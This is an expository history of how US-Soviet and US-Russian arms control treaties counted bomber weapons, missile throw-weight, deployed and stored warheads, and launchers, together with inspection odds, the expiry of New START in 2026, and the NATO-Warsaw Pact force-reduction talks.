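The discount also encourages each side to shift its forces toward bombers, since extra weapons on them count little or not at all against the ceiling. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack on silos. A drafter who fears a first strike can therefore tolerate an undercount of bomber weapons more easily than an undercount of warheads on ICBMs. But the undercount is a problem for a drafter who wants to know how much destruction each side could cause.

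START I's counting rules left out many of the weapons on bombers. Under those rules, the parties' data for September 1990 gave the United States 10,563 warheads, of which 8,210 were on ballistic missiles, leaving 2,353 for bombers. Norris and Cochran estimated that American bombers had 4,885 weapons at the end of 1989, about twice as many. The same subtraction for the Soviet Union leaves 855 counted bomber weapons, against their estimate of 1,228. The discount therefore left out a larger share of American bomber weapons than of Soviet ones, as Akhromeyev had feared.

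New START's rule drew criticism in the United States. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argues that the treaty might not force any cut in deployed warheads. A treaty signed in Moscow in 2002 had allowed each side between 1,700 and 2,200. A country at the bottom of that range might have 1,500 warheads on missiles and 50 bombers carrying four weapons each. New START would count each bomber as one warhead, for a total of 1,550. That is the new limit, so the country would not have to remove any weapons.

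The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended New START's rule for counting bomber weapons. It conceded that the treaty undercounts warheads if weapons stored at active bomber bases should count as deployed, and that satellites cannot monitor those weapons. But satellites can track the number of Russian bombers, and fifteen years of START I had shown what each type could carry. The Center also cited Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, who saw no fundamental departure from START I, which had also undercounted bomber weapons.

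Pifer was right about the principle, and both treaties count a bomber that carries only bombs as one warhead. For cruise missiles, the discount grew from half of a full American load to 95 percent of it. An analyst who knows the number of bombers and their capacity can still work out the maximum number of weapons they could carry, so the rule hides little from the other government's experts. It misleads mainly people who read the headline total as a count of weapons.

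START I's ceilings did not cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Akhromeyev insisted in 1987 that a treaty without them would be pointless, because either side could get around it at sea. Howe replied that ships mix nuclear and non-nuclear missions and that shielding could hide a warhead from inspectors' instruments. The two governments dealt with these missiles in politically binding declarations outside the treaty.

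## Capping missile throw-weight in the START talks

A warhead count covers what a missile carries, or what the parties have agreed to assume it carries, but not how much more it could lift. That worried many American officials in the 1970s and 1980s, because Soviet missiles were much bigger than American ones, and by the early 1980s the Soviet Union led by about three to one in total throw-weight. American officials drew up options for a throw-weight ceiling in 1972, and START I set one in 1991.

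### MIRVs or throw-weight

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, chaired the committee that prepared American positions for the SALT II talks. In autumn 1972 it considered three possible ceilings, and *SALT II*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's Historical Office, gives his view of each. He thought a ceiling at the Soviet level would be easy to negotiate and would prevent further Soviet growth, but he doubted that it would do much for the United States. A ceiling at the American level would force the Soviet Union to give up both the SS-9, then the only Soviet missile that could threaten American silos, and its planned replacement. A ceiling between the two would restrict the SS-9 somewhat and leave the United States room to grow.

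Throw-weight mattered because of MIRVs. A missile with one warhead can destroy only one silo, however large the warhead, but the same throw-weight divided among MIRVs can threaten eight or ten. The historian James Cameron reports in *Negotiating Primacy* that in February 1974 American officials called the old Soviet lead in throw-weight "strategically meaningless", but warned that without limits on MIRVed ICBMs the lead could give Moscow new options for attacking American forces.

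At a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August 1974, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, asked James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, whether the United States could let the Soviet Union have more launch vehicles overall in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger called MIRVs "a lot of crap" and saw no value in a lead if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw-weight. He cited the Poseidon submarine missile, whose warheads were too weak and too inaccurate to destroy a Soviet silo. He wanted what he called "essential equivalence", which required roughly equal throw-weight.

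In 1972 Kissinger had told Nixon that the Soviet advantage in throw-weight would become a real threat to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, as the Soviet MIRV program went on. But he and his staff paid more attention to what Moscow might accept, so they preferred to bargain over launchers, MIRVed missiles and warheads. In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok. According to *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a chronology of the negotiations, the two sides would have the same total number of missiles and bombers and the same number of MIRVed missiles. The formula did not mention throw-weight.

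People could make either side appear to be ahead by choosing which unit to count. The 1970s Time article *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that Soviet missiles had up to 120 percent more throw-weight, while American missiles carried almost twice as many warheads. The Harvard professor Paul Doty said that American hawks argued throw-weight, and that "if you are a dove, you argue warheads".

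Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, made the hawks' argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, and Pentagon officials had similar fears. In the scenario they feared, a couple of hundred heavy Soviet missiles with accurate MIRVs could destroy nearly all the Minuteman silos, leaving most Soviet missiles unused. The American president would still have submarines, but their warheads could not destroy the remaining Soviet silos. If he attacked Soviet cities, the unused Soviet missiles would destroy American cities, so he might do nothing. Nitze called this a "one-sided instability". Unless SALT dealt with it, he wrote, the United States would be giving Moscow "the potential for a military and political victory if deterrence failed".

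Much of the American government had doubted this in 1972. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a first strike on Minuteman would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and the Air Force considered the danger grossly overdrawn. Analysts at the National Security Council expected the submarines to deter an attack even if the silos became vulnerable. Cameron criticizes Nitze for helping to narrow the American debate to the danger facing American silos. Most Soviet warheads were in silos, so the Soviet Union had more to lose from a first strike.

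### From Reagan's first proposal to a 50 percent cut

Ronald Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed", partly because it limited launchers instead of warheads or throw-weight. His officials thought throw-weight was the best way to compare the destructive potential of American and Soviet forces, according to Kartchner's *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987* (1988), a Naval Postgraduate School study.

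The best argument for counting throw-weight is that a missile's owner can use spare payload for more warheads, bigger warheads, better guidance equipment or decoys. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), a paper from a conservative American think tank, put total Soviet throw-weight at 11.9 million pounds and the American total at 4.4 million. It argued that Moscow could therefore add several thousand more warheads to its existing missiles than Washington could, without losing much explosive power or accuracy. American missiles were close to full. The Pentagon had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but kept it at three, because fitting seven would have made each one too small.

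In May 1982 Reagan proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third and, in a second phase, reducing throw-weight to equal levels. The chronology dates the formal American proposal to June and lists "substantial reductions" in throw-weight in the first phase, along with ceilings of 5,000 missile warheads and 850 missiles for each side. The two accounts are compatible if the first-phase missile cuts would also have reduced throw-weight, leaving equal levels to the second phase.

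The administration then tried other ways to reduce throw-weight. During the second round of talks, it proposed removing two thirds of the launchers for the SS-18 and SS-19, the newest large Soviet missiles. This would have cut throw-weight without setting an explicit limit on it. Its draft treaty of July 1983 included a throw-weight ceiling but left the number blank.

On 1 November 1985 the United States proposed that whichever side had more throw-weight cut it by 50 percent. The chronology puts Soviet throw-weight at over 5,400 metric tons and American throw-weight at less than 1,900. The proposal would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 2,700 tons and allowed the United States to add about 800, although it named neither country and sounded neutral.

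### Accuracy, which nobody proposed to count

Soviet negotiators refused any direct limit on throw-weight in 1982 and 1983, and Kartchner found that they kept resisting in later years. They accused the Americans of inventing the issue to label Soviet missiles destabilizing. They also said that equal levels would break the principle of "equality and equal security" because the Soviet Union would have to give up more.

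The Soviets' technical objection to capping throw-weight was about accuracy. In October 1985 Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that doubling a warhead's accuracy was worth an eightfold increase in its explosive power. His arithmetic is sound, because blast pressure close to an explosion falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only an eighth of the power to crush it. *Time* reported that American warheads could land within a quarter of a mile of the target and Soviet ones within half a mile, and that the Minuteman III's three warheads had a combined yield of 600 kilotons. By those figures, one 200-kiloton American warhead was as dangerous to a silo as a 1,600-kiloton Soviet warhead.

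The Pentagon had made much the same argument in 1972, when its representatives told Kissinger's committee that only limits on accuracy could protect Minuteman, because good guidance would remove the need for large warheads and eventually for large throw-weight. American practice also fits Akhromeyev's argument better than the hawks'. According to a footnote in the Heritage Foundation's paper, the United States had reduced the throw-weight of its nuclear forces by nearly 75 percent since the 1960s while making them more advanced.

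But accuracy would be a poor measure for a treaty to limit. An observer can record where a test warhead lands, but only the owner knows exactly where it was aimed. Engineers can also improve a missile's guidance without changing its outward appearance. Observers can at least estimate throw-weight from a missile's flight. Throw-weight also becomes more dangerous as accuracy improves, because a heavy missile with good guidance can carry many small warheads that can each destroy a silo. It was therefore a poor guide to which side was ahead in 1985, but a better guide to which side could expand its forces fastest later.

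### One ceiling for both sides

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to halve the number of SS-18s, which carried much of the Soviet throw-weight. By the Washington summit of December 1987, the Soviet side had also accepted a 50 percent cut in total throw-weight, but the two sides still had to agree on how to record this commitment. A State Department memorandum records the discussion on 9 December, when Nitze, Akhromeyev and their teams went through a draft.

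Nitze asked why the Soviet text described the cut as "approximately" 50 percent. Akhromeyev answered that nobody had done the calculations yet. Nitze also objected to putting the cut in a "unilateral statement" by the Soviet Union, because he wanted a formal record. His colleague Ronald Lehman explained that the level left after the Soviet cut should become a ceiling on both sides and go into the treaty.

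Akhromeyev at first took this to mean that both countries would cut by half. Lehman explained that only the Soviet Union would cut, and that neither side would later build above the resulting level. Akhromeyev did not object, but he asked again whether the promise could stay in a unilateral statement, which he said would have the force of a treaty commitment. Nitze replied that a statement binding both sides was no longer unilateral, and Akhromeyev gave way.

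The wording mattered because a unilateral Soviet promise would have shown plainly who was giving something up. A common ceiling made the obligation look mutual, although only the Soviet Union had to scrap anything to meet it. Akhromeyev understood this, and later in the meeting he said that a proposed limit on ICBM warheads might apply equally in legal terms but would in practice be a Soviet concession because of how the two forces were built. He also cited the throw-weight cut as a step Moscow had taken without anything comparable in return.

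START I capped throw-weight at 3,600 metric tons. The chronology describes this as a 46 percent Soviet reduction, which implies a starting total of nearly 6,700 tons, well above the roughly 5,400 tons of 1985. The difference probably comes from newer missiles and from the treaty's counting rule, which credits each type with the most it has ever carried in a test. A 50 percent cut would have set the ceiling at about 3,330 tons. A Russian recollection in the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* may explain why the cut was smaller. According to this account, Moscow insisted on its own throw-weight figures because a deeper cut might have forced it to remove too many heavy missiles, which the treaty was already halving.

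The United States had less than 1,900 tons of missile throw-weight in 1985, so it could have almost doubled its force without reaching the ceiling. According to Cameron, American officials had acknowledged internally that the demand for a 50 percent cut would apply only to the Soviet Union, because American forces were already below the proposed level.

### How to weigh a missile

Each side's total was the sum of the throw-weights assigned to its deployed missiles, so the negotiators needed a number for every type. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* contains the rules (an SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile). An existing type was assigned the greatest throw-weight it had shown in any flight test. The parties rounded each value to the nearest 50 kilograms. Rounding could change a missile's value by at most 25 kilograms, so even for a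 force of 1,000 missiles the error could not exceed 25 tons, or 0.7 percent of the ceiling.

The harder problem was deciding which parts of a missile count as useful weight. The American government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol*, explains each choice.

| Part of the missile | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Reentry vehicles, decoys and test instruments that separate from the last rocket stage | Yes |
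| A separate device that carries and releases the warheads | Yes |
| The last rocket stage itself, with its remaining fuel | Only if that stage releases the warheads |
| Anything dropped in the last 1,000 metres per second of acceleration | Yes |
| Anything dropped earlier | No |
| The shroud, a nose cover that protects the load on the way up | No |
| Fuel that the last stage burns before releasing its load | No |

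The 1,000 metres-per-second rule closed a loophole. If a missile's last stage stopped firing at 7,000 metres per second and only the weight still attached at that moment counted, the owner could load half a ton of ballast and drop it at 6,900. The owner would have shown that the missile could throw the extra half ton nearly to full range, but none of it would count toward the treaty total. In a crisis the owner could replace the ballast with warheads without a long test program. Under the rule, everything that separates within 1,000 metres per second of the final speed counts, which here means anything dropped after the stage reaches 6,000. The drafters ignored weight dropped earlier because it would fall too far short to prove anything useful.

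The Soviet Union demanded that throw-weight exclude the shroud, reasoning that a cover that only protects the load in the atmosphere has no military use. The American commentary accepts this reasoning but notes that a party might use a heavy shroud to test extra lifting capacity.

Counting the last stage could greatly increase a missile's throw-weight. If an empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, holds 500 kilograms of remaining fuel and carries a load of 2,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is 3,500 kilograms when the stage releases the warheads and 2,000 when a separate device does. The Americans thought both sides had written the rule that counts the stage specifically for the Soviet SS-N-23. When the text was nearly settled, the Soviets announced that they had no missiles whose last stage released the warheads. The United States accepted the lower figure for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right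 to challenge any future missile built like it.

The negotiators had to agree on what "weight" meant, since an object coasting through space weighs nothing. In February 1991 the Soviet side declared that the word meant static weight at sea level, and the Americans accepted that definition.

The farther a missile has to fly, the less it can carry, so an owner could understate a new type's throw-weight by testing it only at very long range with a light load. The protocol therefore required the reported figure to be at least the greatest load the missile could send 11,000 kilometres from land or 9,500 from a submarine. The owner calculated this load by its own methods, but had to assume full fuel tanks. Early test missiles may carry extra instruments and fly short distances, so the first seven flight tests did not count unless one of them exceeded the later tests by more than 20 percent or 250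 kilograms, whichever was less.

When the parties disagreed about a missile's throw-weight, the owner's figure stood until a joint commission resolved the dispute. The naval treaties had given owners similar benefit of the doubt on declared tonnage. But the other side could observe the flight tests. The owner had to announce two tests of each new type in advance, so that the other government had time to prepare its sensors.

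### The fights over telemetry and new types

A missile under test radios measurements of its performance to the ground. An observer can use these signals, called telemetry, to work out the missile's mass. In space, an engine's thrust divided by the acceleration it produces gives the mass it is pushing. For example, an engine with 200,000 newtons of thrust that produces an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared is pushing 5,000 kilograms. If the acceleration jumps when an object separates, the observer can calculate that object's mass.

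In June 1989 President Bush proposed a ban on encrypting these signals. Edward Rowny, a retired general and veteran negotiator, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that in mid-1991 the Soviet side was still refusing to exchange the data. It later agreed, and START I required the parties to hand over tapes of telemetry and show each other how to play them. According to the American commentary on those rules, from the Federation of American Scientists, if one side complained that a tape was incomplete or of poor quality, the other had 30 days to explain why or, if possible, provide a new copy.

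The last open issue was how much a missile had to change before it became a "new type". START I did not allow a party to raise the number of warheads counted for an existing type, so a party that wanted more warheads on a missile had to have it classed as a new type. A low threshold would make that easy. But if an existing type could grow without limit, it could become able to lift many more warheads than were counted for it.

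Rowny says that the Soviet negotiators refused to use throw-weight as a criterion. But Gorbachev, in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, argued that a 15 percent increase in throw-weight was enough to tell a new missile from an old one, and that each side could check it with its own sensors. The Soviet position had probably changed by then, so the dispute was over the percentage. In mid-July 1991, after four days of talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Secretary of State James Baker announced that only one issue was left. The Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports* described it as the definition of throw-weight. According to Rowny, Bush and Gorbachev settled it over lunch in London a few days later.

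START negotiators agreed that a missile would count as a new type if its throw-weight rose by at least 21 percent and the length of its first stage also changed by at least 5 percent. The protocol separately barred a party from raising the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent. A missile rated at 5,000 kilograms could therefore grow to 6,050, enough for up to five more reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms each, although the treaty's warhead count for the missile would not change.

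The extra weight did count toward the 3,600 tons. The Soviet Union had to cut down to that ceiling, so heavier missiles would mean fewer missiles. The American force of 1985 could have grown by the full 21 percent, to about 2,300 tons, and remained well below the ceiling.

### Rowny and Cameron on the same ceiling

Rowny thought the United States had settled for too little. He called throw-weight "the best measure of a weapon's potential capability" and complained that Bush had revealed his final positions to Gorbachev in order to finish quickly. He thought Bush was wrong to treat the remaining disputes as technical, because they decided how strong the Soviet missile force would be.

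Cameron (2025) argues almost the opposite. He says that both governments claimed to want strategic stability but meant different things by it, and that START I followed the American meaning, which treated heavy Soviet missiles as the main danger. The treaty cut the Soviet SS-18 force in half but let the United States keep improving the accuracy of its submarine missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stated the aim plainly to Reagan: "We want to affect their force structure."

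The ceiling fits Cameron's account well. It limited the one measure in which the Soviet Union had a large lead, and the treaty set no matching limit on accuracy, where the Americans were ahead. But the American worry had some basis. MIRVs had made heavy missiles more dangerous, and officials had said so in private in 1974, before Reagan's rhetoric about stability. The outcome also partly suited the Soviets. Cameron notes that experts in the Soviet foreign ministry saw their silo-based heavy missiles as a liability and supported concessions that would shift the force toward mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Gorbachev thought that once each side could destroy the other, a lead in one kind of weapon hardly mattered, and he wanted relief from the arms race.

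Rowny's own account shows a more serious problem with throw-weight as a unit, which is that it does not measure accuracy. He says that Soviet engineers kept improving the accuracy of the SS-18, so that half the number of the latest version would be as destructive as the entire original heavy missile force. If he was right, the Soviet Union could give up nearly half its throw-weight and lose little of its ability to attack silos. The ceiling would still have limited how many warheads it could add later, but it would have limited the first strike that Nitze had feared much less than the 46 percent cut suggests.

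### New START drops the limit

The ceiling had never restricted the United States, which was already far below it in 1985. It forced a Soviet cut, and START I gave the parties seven years to make their reductions. By 2010 that deadline had long passed.

New START, signed that year, has no throw-weight limit, most likely because none was needed. A limit would also have been expensive to check. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian research group, reports that one goal of the talks was to simplify verification, and that the American side at first wanted unlimited exchange of telemetry. The Russian negotiators saw no value in this because the data would not verify any specific provision of the new treaty. Checking throw-weight limits had been one of telemetry's main uses.

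Dropping the throw-weight limit left a gap. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, so a party can remove some, report a lower number and keep a missile that could lift them again. Measuring throw-weight would show this spare capacity. The treaty limits it more crudely, by capping launchers. The PIR Center considers the inclusion of non-deployed launchers in the cap a Russian achievement, because it reduces how far either side could expand in a breakout.

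## Counting deployed weapons or everything a party holds

A party that takes warheads off a missile can store them instead of destroying them, and no treaty between Washington and Moscow has ever limited stored warheads. Neither START I nor New START tracked or limited warheads once they had left a deployed launcher, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550, while CNA's *US calls for new multilateral arms control agreement* (2026) puts each country's total holdings at around 4,000.

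The first reason for leaving stored warheads out of the count is that they pose a less urgent threat. A warhead in a bunker can't be used in a surprise attack until crews have moved it and mounted it on a missile, and drafters who feared a first strike cared most about weapons ready to fire.

The second reason is that they are very hard to check. A silo is large and stays where it is, but a warhead is about as tall as a person and fits in a truck. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead, and radiation measurements precise enough to prove this could also reveal design secrets. Even if they solved that problem, they could not rule out warheads hidden in an undeclared bunker. An error of 10 percent in a stockpile of 4,000 is 400 warheads, more than a quarter of New START's ceiling.

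### Spare missiles and undefined warheads

START I made an exception for non-deployed missiles that fit mobile launchers, limiting each side to 250. Reloading a silo is slow, and satellites can watch the site, but a crew could drive a mobile launcher into a forest and meet a truck carrying a second missile. To help check the limit, American monitors kept a permanent watch on the Soviet factory that assembled these missiles.

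START I also limited how far a party could lower its count by taking warheads off missiles, to a maximum of 1,250 warheads according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). This indirectly limited reloading, because it restricted the number of empty places on missiles rather than the number of warheads in storage.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 dropped nearly all of these rules. Russia got the legally binding treaty it wanted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains. But the United States refused any counting rule that would require it to eliminate the missiles and warheads it took out of service, and it wanted to be able to return warheads to the deployed force.

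The Moscow Treaty, printed in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, limits "strategic nuclear warheads" as each president had described them in his own statements, and it contains no definition of the term. The phrase "operationally deployed," often used to describe the limit, comes from a statement by President George W. Bush in November 2001. The Americans counted weapons in bunkers at bomber bases, apart from a few spares, and the Russians did not. A base with 20 bombers and 200 weapons in its bunker would have added 200 to an American total and nothing to a Russian one.

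The treaty had no inspections of its own. Its ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads took effect on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

| Item | START I | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a missile in its silo | Number attributed to the missile type | Each party's own count | Actual number |
| Silo with no missile in it | Counts as if it held one | Not counted | Counts toward the limit of 800 |
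| Spare missile in storage | Limited only if it fits a mobile launcher | Not counted | Reported but not limited |
| Weapons in a bunker at a bomber base | Not counted; each bomber has a set number | Counted by the Americans but not the Russians | Not counted; each bomber counts as one warhead |
| Warheads in a central store | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

### New START's limit of 800

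New START's negotiators had little time. START I had taken more than seven years to negotiate, and it was due to expire ten and a half months after Barack Obama took office. *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START* (Evans, 2021), a report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that this pressure led the negotiators to set somewhat limited goals. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, but it did count empty launchers. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed and non-deployed.

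Without the second limit, a party could have kept 700 missiles in silos, dug 300 more silos, left them empty and stored 300 missiles nearby. It would have met the limit on deployed missiles until it loaded the rest. Under the 800 limit, a party with 700 deployed missiles could have at most 100 empty launchers, so a large stock of spare missiles would be of little use.

The margin of 100 also covered ordinary maintenance. The Pentagon's 2014 plan for its forces under the treaty shows how the United States used it:

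| | Deployed | Deployed and non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs and their silos | 400 | 454 |
| Submarine missiles and their tubes | 240 | 280 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 800 |

The 40 empty tubes are about as many as two submarines in overhaul would have. Fifty of the silos were operational ones that the Air Force had emptied but kept in working order, and four were for tests.

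Launchers are easier to count than warheads, but the parties still have to agree on when a disabled or converted launcher no longer counts. To get down to the limit of 800, the United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, 56 in all, and converted some B-52 bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. In 2018 its foreign ministry listed the 56 tubes and 41 bombers, which would have brought the American total to 897 if they still counted. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, was still accusing Washington of unlawfully excluding "several dozen delivery platforms," according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

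### Checking the actual load

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors could give as little as 32 hours' notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts said an object on the missile wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

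Inspectors check only one missile per visit. Suppose a country declares one warhead on each of its 400 ICBMs but puts three on 40 of them. A missile picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being one of the 40. With six visits to missile bases a year, inspectors have about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding a violation in the first year and a 72 percent chance over two years. The country would gain 80 warheads, about 5 percent of the treaty ceiling. Most governments would probably not think that worth the risk, so a small number of inspections was enough to deter cheating. Random checks would not deter cheating on stored warheads in the same way, because inspectors can choose only among the bunkers they know about.

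The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, linking it to American aid for Ukraine. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, wrote in *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, that this was the first time in decades that anyone had tied nuclear arms control to an unrelated issue. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but by the time the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States had gone almost six years without checking warhead loads on site.

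### Putting warheads back on Minuteman III

A count of deployed warheads leaves out those removed from missiles, up to two for each Minuteman III, which originally carried three. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead, and *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996) describes a plan to leave 500 Minuteman IIIs with one each. The treaty never took effect, but the Obama administration later decided to leave a single warhead on each missile, and crews finished the work in June 2014.

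The Air Force could put back at most 800 warheads, since each of its 400 missiles in silos has two empty places. The practical number is probably lower. By the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimates, about half of the missiles carry the W78, an older warhead that fits three to a missile, and the rest carry a single larger W87. The Federation counts roughly 400 spare W78s in the military's reserve, enough to fill the two empty places on each of the 200 or so missiles that carry them. Reloading all 400 missiles would mean replacing the W87s with W78s, and the United States doesn't have enough W78s.

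| | Missiles reloaded | Warheads added | Total on ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only missiles that carry the W78 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Every deployed missile | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

The change would take months at least. A convoy has to bring the warheads to each silo under guard, and a crew has to open the silo and refit the top of the missile. If each of the three missile bases could convert two missiles a week, the 200 W78 missiles would take about 33 weeks and all 400 would take about 67. That rate is an assumption, and a government in a hurry might work faster. The Air Force took about four years to remove the extra warheads after the 2010 decision, but it had no reason to rush.

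Submarines could add more. The 1996 plan gave the navy 336 Trident II missiles with five warheads each, although START I counted that missile as carrying eight. That left room for 1,008 more warheads, but a submarine has to return to port before crews can load them. Bombers would be the quickest to arm, because some of their weapons are already in storage at their bases.

Russia can reload its missiles too. Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began expanding its deployed force, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. One reason to take her warning seriously is that Russia has heavier missiles, which have worried American officials since the 1970s.

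### The warhead freeze of 2020

The only way to limit reloading completely is to count stored warheads as well, and in 2020 both governments briefly accepted this. New START was due to expire the following February, and President Trump's negotiators wanted a ceiling on all warheads, whatever their range. On 16 October Putin proposed extending the treaty for a year without conditions. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, rejected the offer because it did not include a freeze on warheads.

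Four days later the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia would accept a one-year freeze on the total number of warheads each side held, as a political commitment, if the United States added no further conditions. The State Department welcomed this and offered to meet at once to complete a verifiable agreement. But Moscow did not want verification as a condition, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected to having American monitors at Russian weapons plants, as under START I.

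A freeze avoids an argument over ratios, but each side still has to say how many warheads it has, the other has to believe it, and both have to agree on what counts as a warhead. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, gives the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each, compared with CNA's 4,000. The higher figure includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Trump and Putin reached no agreement, and in early 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years, the maximum the treaty allowed.

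### What each government wants to count now

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year. Trump initially called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a new and modernized one. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the American specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed that the two sides had discussed such an understanding, but American officials did not confirm this. Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

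The United States wants a successor to New START to cover far more than deployed strategic weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva on 6 February that it should take into account "all Russian nuclear weapons, both novel and existing strategic systems", and the growth of China's stockpile. He argued, in remarks reproduced in the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, that New START had covered almost all American deployed weapons but only a fraction of Russia's larger stockpile. The treaty left out thousands of shorter-range Russian weapons and new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range torpedo.

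In the same speech DiNanno said that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. This is the kind of reserve that makes reloading possible. A ceiling on all warheads that applied equally to both sides would count that reserve as well as the Russian weapons he complained about, so the United States would find it hard to get a limit on those weapons without accepting one on its own reserve.

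**Russia** has asked to keep New START's units, which are deployed warheads, deployed missiles and bombers, and launchers. Gatilov has said that Russia would in principle join multilateral talks if Britain and France took part. British and French warheads would then presumably count too.

China has not proposed what a ceiling should count, because it refuses to join reduction talks until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. It has an estimated 600 warheads. An equal ceiling of 4,000 total warheads would let China's arsenal grow more than sixfold, and an equal ceiling of 1,000 would require the other two countries to give up about 3,000 each. Neither ceiling seems likely to be acceptable to all three governments.

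A count of deployed missiles and bombers might be easier for China to accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to pass New START's limit of 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. The Council suggests that the three countries could voluntarily observe that limit, but warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. The limit would also do little to address Washington's worry about China's growing number of warheads, since a country can put more warheads on the same number of missiles.

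Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention negotiations on a reduction treaty, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say that a dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

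## Counting soldiers or counting equipment in Europe

Soldiers are as hard to count from outside a country as warheads in a bunker. Even so, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which faced each other across Germany, spent more than fifteen years trying to agree on a ceiling for them. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and closed in early 1989 without a treaty. New talks began there in March 1989, this time on limiting equipment instead of soldiers, and twenty months later the two alliances signed the CFE treaty, which counts tanks, guns and aircraft.

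The MBFR talks covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the West, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the East. In *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) described military manpower as their principal "currency". American politics probably influenced that choice. Senator Mike Mansfield was leading a campaign to bring troops home from West Germany, and the Nixon administration wanted a reason to wait. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the administration argued that the troops were worth more as bargaining chips, because Moscow might withdraw some of its own in return. The Soviet government cared less about the subject. It agreed to attend because the West would then attend a wider conference on European security, which Moscow wanted more.

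### A ceiling or a percentage

In November 1973 NATO proposed that each alliance go down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops in the area. The Pact proposed that both sides cut by the same percentage, about 17 percent, in three yearly steps. By NATO's count, the Pact then had 925,000 ground troops and NATO had 777,000. The Pact's plan would have left 768,000 and 645,000, preserving the Pact's 19 percent lead. NATO's plan would have required the Pact to cut 225,000 troops and NATO 77,000. The Soviet side had objected to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks because it suggested unequal cuts of this kind.

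The Pact defended equal percentage cuts by saying that the two forces were already equal, but for more than two years it gave no figures. In June 1976 it reported 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel as of 1 January. NATO's estimate was only 17,700 higher for the air forces but more than 150,000 higher for the ground forces. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling, on condition that NATO accepted the Pact's data.

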